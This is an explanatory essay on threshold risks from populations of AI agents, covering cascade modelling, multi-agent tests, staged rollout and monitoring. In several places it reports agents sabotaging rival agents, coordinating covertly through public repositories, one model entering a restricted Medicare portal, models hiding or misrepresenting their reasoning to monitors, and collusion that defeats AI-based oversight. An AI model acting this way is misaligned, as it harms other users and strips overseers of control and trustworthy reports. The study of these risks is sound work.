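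These agents had no memory and received only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements described them completely. This makes the close match less impressive, and Baumann and Starnini themselves say it was to be expected. The result they got when they left something out is more useful.

They repeated the prediction with a response that depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing, averaged over all the values of k in the network. On the network with hubs, this method predicted that the posts would spread widely from almost no initial sharing, and its predictions were wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. On the sparse network, it missed the spread of the gun post by up to about 50 points. A safety margin could not correct both errors, because the predictions were too high on the first network and too low on the second.

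Measuring the agent in one large group and applying the result to everyone was usually even worse. Posts spread widely in every network from the smallest start when the researchers applied that response by the fraction of contacts sharing, but hardly spread when they applied it by the number of contacts sharing.

Prediction is hardest near the threshold. If each extra sharer leads to G more, a small error in the measured response grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − G). The factor is 2 when G is 0.5 and 100 when G is 0.99. So a developer can be fairly confident that a population is far from its threshold, but much less confident about the exact critical number.

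The study used only one small model, one prompt and four posts on artificial networks. It still supports testing single agents, as long as the test varies whatever the agents will respond to in use.

### What developers have found in teams

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests in which Claude models worked with or against other agents. In one, an agent had to make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a rate the researchers controlled. As the lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

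In another experiment, the researchers divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent. The agents tended to focus on the facts they all knew and overlook the decisive fact that only one of them had. Scores from single agents would have overstated how well these groups decide.

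Anthropic also varied the number of agents, from 10 to 80, in teams that spent 12 hours building a computer game. Larger teams accepted a smaller fraction of proposed code changes, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the problem mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

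Some failures arose because the agents behaved alike. When 30 agents started on the game at once, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents submitted jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that tried to submit jobs up to 30 times a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. One agent retrying like this might be a nuisance, but the group made the queue nearly useless.

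Small groups could cause harm too. The researchers told three agents to each translate the same program into a different language, without telling them about each other. Agents of every model tested began to sabotage their rivals, in some cases locking them out or running programs that repeatedly killed their work. A test with only one agent on the server would not have revealed this, because the agent would have had no rivals. By the end, 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs had reached a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled.

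The largest published team had one agent leading 999 helpers. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Two problems arose before teams reached that size. In Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively until they moved to a platform that recorded which pieces remained to be proved. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

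The shortage on the shared machine is a simple overload, like too many inverters sharing one setting, and a developer could probably have estimated the limit from one agent's peak use. The risk of agents losing track of the project could not have been estimated this way, because a lone agent has no other agents' work to follow. For the run with 1,000 agents, Anthropic gave each one a separate virtual machine and had them coordinate through a shared database. Because this changed the medium as well as the number of agents, the success of that run doesn't mean that 1,000 agents would be safe in another set-up.

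For safety, the agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. But Martin calls the run a toy experiment, and one successful run at full size gives little evidence of how often such a team would fail.

### Limits that better tests will not remove

A developer can copy its own model a thousand times, but it cannot know which other companies' agents the copies will meet. With ten models available, a market with four sellers could have 715 different mixes of models. Testing only a few mixes could easily mislead the developer, because in Lee's simulated markets some mixes kept prices high and others hardly did.

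Small changes to a model's surroundings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the reminder to check the workspace mattered as much as which model was used. Customers write their own instructions, and no developer can test them all.

Testing is also harder when agents learn. A test of the pricing software at German petrol stations would have had to run for about a year, or reproduce a year's learning in less time. An AI developer may have replaced its model before a year-long test ends.

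The cost of querying the model limits these tests. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million queries for each post. Doubling the largest number of contacts would take about eight million, because the number of queries grows with the square of that maximum. Adding memory or a range of personalities would create more combinations to measure. One way to save money is to train small programs to imitate the language model's decisions. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a project called Light Society, which tried this in a network of 10,000 agents and varied the share of agents run by such programs from none to all. Such comparisons are necessary because programs that imitate each agent almost correctly could still give the wrong result for the whole network, especially near a threshold.

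### The European code of practice

In July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account at that time of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

The chapter applies to models, not to the complete systems that companies build from them. Under it, developers should still consider, as far as they can foresee, the other software that a model will become part of. Its list of possible sources of risk includes collusion with other AI systems and conflict or poor coordination between them. A developer that signs the code should therefore at least think about interaction, but the code does not set a minimum number of agents or require a population test.

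Under another clause, which could eventually matter more, developers agree to use "at least the state of the art" in assessing risks, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule a risk out. As tests of interacting agents improve, it will become harder to argue that testing one agent at a time meets that standard.

### Watching agents after release

No test can reproduce every partner and setting, so there is a good case for relying more on monitoring after release, when the agents, their instructions and their numbers are real. Observation has already revealed unplanned links between agents. For example, Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In a report on multi-agent risks, the Gradient Institute recommends combining simulations with observational data.

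Monitors that watch each agent separately can miss what a group is doing. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to different copies of Claude. Anderson notes that OpenAI once removed its agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. When agents from several companies interact, each company may have only its own records.

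A deeper weakness is that, as on the Millennium Bridge, visible trouble may not start until the population has passed its critical number. It would therefore be better to measure the equivalent of damping. An operator could leave a harmless message containing a random string in a shared store and count how often agents repeat it. Because no agent would invent the same string by chance, each repeat would be evidence of influence. Lütje could not establish influence from the shared formats on the German wiki.

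If each appearance of the string leads to an average of R more, and R is below 1, the string will appear an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) times in total. Suppose R grows in proportion to the number of agents and reaches 1 at 1,000. The string would then appear about 2 times with 500 agents, 5 times with 800 and 10 times with 900. This increase would give the operator a warning while every message still died out. However, a harmless string might spread less readily than a useful exploit. In Baumann and Starnini's denser random network, the starting fraction needed for a post to take off varied by a factor of 3.5 between posts, so an operator would need to try several kinds of message.

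## Gradual adoption as a way to control crowd size

A warning from a planted message is useful only if the operator can still stop adding agents when it comes. This suggests managing a hazard that depends on the number of agents by adding them slowly, watching for signs of trouble, and halting the additions or withdrawing some agents if they appear. Arup did much the same on the Millennium Bridge when it added employees to the deck in groups.

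Gradual adoption works only if somebody controls the number of agents, warning signs appear before the harm, and the operator can stop or reverse the growth before the population reaches the threshold. Slow growth alone is not enough. Solar power took years to spread in Germany, but the 50.2 Hz problem did not show up in normal operation, and the inverters needed an expensive retrofit. At German petrol stations, the first visible sign was the harm, which appeared about a year after competing stations had adopted the software.

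### Growth and response time

Suppose the threshold is 1 million agents, the number in use doubles every month, and it takes two months to notice a sign, agree on what it means and stop the growth. The population doubles twice in those two months, so the sign has to appear by 250,000 agents. In general,

latest warning = critical number ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

A sign that early may be faint. If the agents reduce the medium's damping in proportion to their number, as walkers do, a quarter of the critical number removes only a quarter of the damping. Constant small knocks would then move the medium only 15 per cent more than they would with no agents. If the planted string's spread also depends on numbers in this way, the string would appear 1.3 times on average instead of once.

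| Time to detect and respond | Latest warning (agents) | Typical motion, compared with the empty medium | Average appearances of a planted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 250,000 | 1.15 times | 1.3 |
| One month | 500,000 | 1.4 times | 2 |
| Half a month | 710,000 | 1.8 times | 3.4 |
| One day | 977,000 | 6.6 times | 44 |

A faster response therefore helps twice, because the warning can come later and is much stronger by then.

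If an operator with 200,000 agents adds 900,000 copies in a single day, the population passes 250,000 in the second hour and 1 million in the twenty-second. An operator who needs two months to respond would spend nearly all of that time above the threshold. The operator would have to add the copies in batches instead, waiting after each batch at least as long as a sign takes to appear.

An update can push a population over the threshold without adding any agents. Suppose there are 600,000 agents, the threshold is 1 million, and a new version responds twice as strongly to what the others do. Giving every agent the new version lowers the threshold to 500,000, which puts the population over it. If the operator instead updates a few agents at a time, the population reaches the threshold when two thirds of them have the new version. The operator then has a chance to notice a change earlier, when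 a tenth or a third have it.

### Staged release, limits and rollback

Companies already release AI agents in stages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a system in which each new version starts at 1 to 5 per cent while staff watch measures such as the error rate and how often the agent hands a customer over to a person. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar trial for agents that modify themselves. The operator can limit the new version's share of requests, its users, its tools and the number of times it may use them. If the trial goes badly, the old version returns, but this *rollback* does not reverse the agent's effects outside the software, such as payments it has made.

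A small trial can miss interactions between new agents if it spreads them too thinly. For example, a trial across 5,000 local markets with two sellers each might give new pricing software to 5 per cent of the sellers. If the company picks the 500 sellers at random, both sellers will have the software in only about 12 markets. If it picks whole markets, both will have it in 250. Both trials include the same number of sellers, but the second is far more likely to reveal an effect like the one at the petrol stations.

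Limited previews start with a few chosen customers. In late June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). In September, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned wider access within days. Previews this short could catch a fault that shows up quickly, but not one that takes a year to develop.

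Rate limits restrict how much each customer can use an agent without limiting the number of customers. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, Pro subscribers could send it 400 messages a month and other paying users could send 40, according to MacRumors (2025).

A cap on how many agents each user can run at once would limit the size of the crowd more directly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest number of agents that each user of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, ran at once during a week in June. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time, and most of the rest never ran more than two. A cap of two would therefore barely affect them today, but it would stop them from later running five or more, as 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's own staff did. The total number of agents could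 still grow as new users joined.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off,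 but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update.

Staff monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to return everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

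Withdrawing the update took about as long as releasing it, so the weak point was detecting the problem. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so running the same trial for more weeks might have produced equally good results. A slower release would probably still have helped. Five per cent of ChatGPT's users was 25 million people, and their feedback could well have exposed the problem by Sunday while everyone else kept the old version.

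Each copy of the model flattered its own user regardless of what other copies did, so the harm didn't arise from interaction. It grew in proportion to the number of users and had no threshold. A tester who looked for sycophancy could have found it in one copy. If a hazard needs a crowd, though, every copy in a small trial might behave perfectly.

### How fast AI and agents are spreading

Overall use of AI is growing at a moderate pace. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people use it, up from 16.3 per cent a quarter earlier. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), reported more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses in *The Work Now Within Reach*. By early December, ChatGPT alone had over 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超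 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Agents are spreading much faster. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports a 189-fold increase in about ten months among non-developers at client organisations. Growth also comes in bursts. A Chinese news report, 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, says that use of OpenAI's agents rose 2.5-fold in the week after GPT-5.6 became generally available. By 21 July they had 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026).

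The table applies each growth rate to the invented threshold of 1 million agents, with two months to respond.

| What grew | Growth | Latest warning (agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using AI | 16.3 to 17.8 per cent in three months | 940,000 |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 900 million to 1.2 billion in about ten months | 940,000 |
| Weekly Codex users | Fivefold in five months | 525,000 |
| Non-developers using Codex at organisations | 189-fold in about ten months | 350,000 |
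| Use of OpenAI's agents after a launch | 2.5-fold in one week | 340 |

The last row is not a forecast, since no product keeps growing that fast for two months. But during that burst, even a company that could respond within a week would have needed a warning by the time there were 400,000 agents.

These figures mostly count people, and one person can run many agents. An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day in June, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. By mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent work for each workday of human work, according to Friar. If other workplaces follow, the number of agents could multiply even if the number of users stays the same.

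### What growth figures miss and withdrawal cannot undo

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from all users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about two weeks later the government let roughly 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and that Fable 5 returned within days.

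A developer that has published its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw the model from use, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running copies. The Marketing AI Institute raised this point after the GPT-4o rollback. The developer therefore has to complete any gradual rollout before publishing the weights.

Rival firms also control only their own agents. If four firms each run 300,000 agents in the same medium, each is at 30 per cent of a threshold of 1 million, but together they exceed it by 200,000. If only one firm stops, it may lose its customers to the other three. Competition can also loosen existing limits. 董 reports that Anthropic raised the weekly limit on its coding agent by 50 per cent within hours of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had passed 7 million users.

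Agents that people depend on are slow and difficult to withdraw. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) notes that even small changes to a chatbot can provoke a backlash. When OpenAI replaced its default model in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months. If customers needed three months' notice before losing an agent, the warning in the monthly-doubling example would have to come by the time there were 125,000 agents. Withdrawing every agent at once might also do damage, much as data centres disturb the grid when they disconnect together. Some effects would outlast the agents that caused them, as one group's changed opinion did in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment with stubborn agents.

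The hardest problem may be knowing which number to watch. In the four weeks that Johnston and colleagues examined, fewer than 1 per cent of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3 per cent of users at client organisations and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. Microsoft estimates that 31.3 per cent of working-age people in the United States use AI, compared with 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. A world total would hide these differences, and the relevant crowd can be smaller still, such as two petrol stations in one town or the agents on one message board. If the threshold were 1,000 agents in one shared store, a single customer could cross it in an afternoon without visibly changing any adoption figure.

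### Limits on sectors and platforms

One answer is to set limits for each sector instead of for each developer. ENTSO-E's 6 GW ceiling on solar capacity with the same cut-off setting applied to the total, regardless of who had made the inverters. A financial regulator could cap the share of a market's trading that relies on any one model, but it would first have to find out which models traders use. Some limits would also be awkward to divide. In a town with two petrol stations, only one could have the software, which would give its owner an advantage over the other.

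The owner of a shared medium is often better placed to set a limit, because it can count the agents from every company. The Clifton Suspension Bridge closes at the balloon festival's busiest times, and stock exchanges pause trading after extreme price moves. A code repository or message board could cap the number of agents active at once. The cap has to limit the number of agents, not just the work the platform accepts. Otherwise, agents may flood the platform with requests, as they did in Anthropic's test with a limited queue. A platform's owner may also struggle to tell agents from people, and the owner of a package store may not realise that agents are using it to talk to each other.

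Shared incident reports would help with detection. Each of the four firms with 300,000 agents could learn from signs another firm had noticed, provided the reports recorded how many agents were present and what they shared. Bridge designers lacked this help before 2000 because few had heard about the earlier footbridges that swayed. Reports would not let anyone stop a rival's growth, though, so they would work best alongside limits set by a regulator or platform.

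Limiting the number of copies of a model does not control a danger that depends on how capable each copy is. If one copy can break into a well-defended computer system, there is no safe number to start with. In April 2026, Anthropic shared its Mythos model, which had powerful cybersecurity abilities, only with selected partners, according to The Information. A preview like this protects people mainly by restricting who can use the model, and each partner may still run thousands of copies.

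## Are threshold risks from AI likelier in populations than in single models?

If one copy of a model can do serious damage, the model has crossed a threshold of ability or aims rather than numbers. Two tests can distinguish these kinds of threshold. The first is to add copies of the model without changing it. If the harm is absent with one copy and appears with many, it is a population hazard. The second is to use one copy and make it more capable or change its aims. If the harm appears then, it is a single-model hazard.

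Some harms grow with the number of copies but are not population hazards in this sense. GPT-4o's flattery and rare failures are examples, because one copy can cause the harm by itself.

### The case for populations

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as pricing software may have done at German petrol stations.

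Miscoordination can occur with only two agents. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, so the figures don't show how often agents would clash on real roads.

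In one experiment on conflict, groups of agents played a repeated game in which each agent could gain by taking advantage of the others. Later generations inherited the strategies that had worked. Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. The three models had similar abilities at the start, so a test of ability would not have predicted the difference.

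Neither experiment looked for a critical number. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, a few of which come closer to a threshold. One is the build-up of errors in a network. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered the same ten factual questions about each article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, although each step removed only about 6 per cent of the correct answers that remained. The damage depends on the length of the chain, as in a traffic slowdown, but here it has no sharp onset.

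Another risk factor is unstable dynamics. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical work in which changing how often learning programs try something new can abruptly alter the behaviour of the whole group. In other theoretical work they cite, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows, though they knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems. They also consider groups that acquire goals or abilities none of their members has, but knew of no example among language-model agents that posed an obvious risk.

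Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take this last idea furthest. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. In their example, one agent searches for market news, a second extracts figures from company filings, a third analyses them, and a fourth hands out the work and assembles the report.

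A hypothetical calculation shows how such an ability could depend on a critical number of agents. Suppose a task needs four skills, and each agent has one of the four, picked at random. Three agents can never do the task. Four agents have all the skills between them 9 per cent of the time, ten agents 78 per cent, and twenty agents 99 per cent, although no individual agent is more capable in the larger groups. The agents still have to find each other and divide the work, so a better coordinating program could make the ability appear suddenly in a population that had not grown. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not recognise the change straight away, but their paper is an argument about a future network and contains no experiment.

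### Many agents, few models

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones. This is reasonable, but they give no count of agents by model.

Agents that share a model tend to fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents respond to the same news, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a bad mistake, and the medium can absorb 100 mistakes at once. If the agents are copies of one model, they all make the mistake together, so there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 mistakes at once. If they run different models that fail independently, they make about 10 mistakes on average and almost never more than 100.

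| Models in use | Agents on each model | Average number of mistakes | Chance of more than 100 mistakes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | about 1 in 20 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | practically none |

Splitting 1,000 agents evenly among five models, instead of running them all on one, makes trouble about five times as likely, but it usually involves 200 agents instead of 1,000. Using several models makes the threshold hard to reach only when no single model, or likely combination of models, has enough agents to cross it.

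Different models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when they came from different companies.

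Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work on a narrower subject found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer. An earlier test of 37 models, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that every model got wrong, including some on which all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

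Some wrong options are tempting, and people might well choose them too. These figures also describe mistakes in an exam rather than actions in a shared medium, and they don't show how often two models are both wrong. They are good evidence against assuming that adding a second supplier makes errors independent, but much weaker evidence that deployed agents will cause harm together.

Kim and colleagues studied an outcome closer to actual harm by simulating a job market. Each of 20 firms used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interview anywhere. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 per cent had none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75 per cent, because all the firms would interview the same people. Rejection by every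 employer shuts someone out of work, even though each rejection is ordinary on its own, so this is a population hazard that involves no feedback. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuited to the job.

In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill, and firms that had been turned down could make further offers. When all the firms shared a model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the applicants the model favoured had more offers to choose from. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the best applicants. Shared errors can therefore hurt some people and help others, and the outcome depends on how the market works as well as on the models.

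### When one copy is enough

Developers' safety frameworks mostly concern single models. They set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. This threshold doesn't depend on how many copies of the model are running, because a single copy could give that help.

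Checking each model separately can still miss harm that two models can cause together. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that split harmful tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. The capable model did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weaker model did the parts that the capable one would have refused. When the task was to write vulnerable computer code, the pair succeeded 43 per cent of the time and each model alone less than 3 per cent. The critical number in this case was two models, though a person had to divide the work between them.

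According to the Australian government, one case there involved a single agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the company told the agency that runs the portal.

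OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the incident and says it occurred during the company's internal training and evaluation. It refers to "models" and "websites" in the plural, so more than one agent may have been involved in the wider episode. None of these accounts describes many agents as necessary for getting into the portal. The harm seems to have been modest, but it came from a model that no customer was using, so a cap on customers would not have prevented it.

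Some people who build these systems expect worse. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. These accounts are mostly anonymous and describe tests that outsiders can't inspect, so they are evidence of serious concern but don't measure the risk. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

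Mills also describes the same unreleased models making rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. This weakens the case for a patchwork AGI, which assumes that single models will have large gaps in their abilities for other agents to fill. If one model can do nearly everything, it may reach a dangerous threshold before any group of weaker agents does.

A model with no public users can still run in many copies. Mills attributes the attack on Hugging Face to unreleased models, and about 700 agents took part in it. A company can create a population hazard entirely inside its own test environments.

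### When many copies act as one

The distinction between populations and single models may be a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can form a *group agent*, much as people form a corporation, and that copies of one model are well placed to do so. Their aims may differ less than those of people in a group, they can exchange information very quickly, and one coordinator can in principle deal with all of them directly. On this view, a thousand copies are one agent, and adding more only increases its capacity to pursue an aim it had from the start.

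Suppose a model wants to break into a computer system, which takes 10,000 hours of attempts, and the owner changes the system's defenses every week, so that any unfinished attack has to start over. One copy working around the clock would need more than a year, so it never succeeds. Sixty copies sharing the work finish within the week. This passes the test for a population hazard because the harm appears only when there are enough copies. Each copy also counts as benign, because it achieves nothing alone.

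When many copies of a model share a bad aim, the remedy is still the same as for a single model. A tester could, at least in principle, find the aim in one copy, and retraining the model to remove it would make any number of copies safe in this respect. The walkers on the Millennium Bridge had no bad aim to find, so the engineers had to change the bridge.

Whether copies act as one seems to depend on their instructions and on what each copy knows. In Anthropic's experiments, copies with competing tasks sabotaged each other, and many agents on the message board stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. But many agents building a game independently chose the same name for their work. Copies can therefore behave alike and still get in each other's way.

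The division does not hold for copies that pursue a common aim, which affects safety methods as well as definitions. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another. Hammond and colleagues warn that these schemes fail if the two systems collude, and that very few researchers have tested how well the schemes withstand collusion. If a model and its monitor are copies that act as one, adding more monitors may not help.

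### Are population hazards easier to control?

One could still worry less about populations than about single models, because a population takes time to build up, its problems are visible, and people can remove agents or change the medium. For example, Arup added dampers to a bridge, and electricians changed the settings on hundreds of thousands of solar systems before any of them caused a blackout.

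Tomašev and colleagues offer the best support for this optimistic reading. They suggest that a system of many agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because people can regulate interactions between agents more easily than they can inspect one model's hidden reasoning. They propose a market for agents with rules, identities, records and circuit breakers like those of a stock exchange. Mild breakers would raise the cost of each interaction or slow down particular agents, and the most drastic would pause all non-essential activity.

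Speed is one difficulty. The steepest part of the Flash Crash took less than five minutes, and agents can pass things on faster than that. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles with each step, it takes 20 steps to reach a million, but only about 0.1 per cent are affected after ten. An alarm set at 1 per cent would go off at the fourteenth step. If each step lasts a second, that leaves six seconds, which could be enough for an automatic breaker to stop the spread but not for a person.

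An emergency pause would exempt essential activity, so the agents that a hospital or a power company cannot do without would keep running. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a related danger, that the network could grow faster than its safeguards if connecting new agents becomes almost free.

Some population hazards are hard to detect. The German solar inverters gave no sign of a problem in normal operation, and higher fuel margins took about a year to appear. Agents could make hazards even harder to detect by learning to stay just below a fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to change and remain secret.

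Most of the proposed safeguards also do not exist yet. The market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and connected to them through guarded channels. But the OpenAI agents that filled a German wiki with their reports were already on the open internet.

The optimistic reading therefore suits a slow medium whose owner can count the agents and remove some, such as a footbridge or a single company's message store. It suits open networks much less well. The reading also depends on single-model hazards being harder to notice or reverse, which is true of only some. A developer can switch off a model it has kept private, but a weapon design stays dangerous after the model that produced it is gone.

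### Odds and types of harm

None of these sources supports a numerical comparison of how likely the two kinds of threshold are. Hammond and colleagues left out risks that a single system could cause in much the same way, so their work cannot serve as a comparison. They also say that researchers need new methods to find out how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are. Kim and colleagues counted shared mistakes, not injuries or losses. The Medicare breach is one event, with no count of the occasions on which similar models stayed within their limits. The best-known population cases are also a selected sample.

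Even with better data, the answer would depend on whether the comparison is per system or in total. Suppose that each year developers build ten leading models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster alone, and companies set up 100,000 groups of agents that share a medium, each with a one in a million chance. Each model would be 10,000 times as dangerous as each group, but the expected number of disasters would be 0.1 a year from models and the same from groups. Nobody knows any of these four numbers to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size in one of them would make one total ten times the other.

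It is more useful to compare the two by type of harm.

| Harm | What one copy can do | What more copies add | Likelier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders all sell at once | Usually too little to move the price | Sales at the same moment | Number of agents |
| Prices stay above the competitive level | Little without a rival that responds | Quick answers to price cuts | Number of sellers using the software |
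| An applicant is rejected everywhere | Reject the applicant once | Remove the alternatives | Share of employers using similar models |
| A break-in to a computer system | Sometimes the whole break-in | Speed and more targets | Ability or aims of one model |
| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly all the help needed | Skills or permissions that one model lacks | Ability of one model |
| A harmful project too large for one copy | Have the aim but not the capacity | Capacity | Aims first, then number |

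These entries are judgements, and improvements in the models could change them. The 10,000-hour break-in would take six copies instead of sixty if the model worked ten times as fast. At sixty times the speed, one copy could do it alone, and the break-in would become a single-model hazard.
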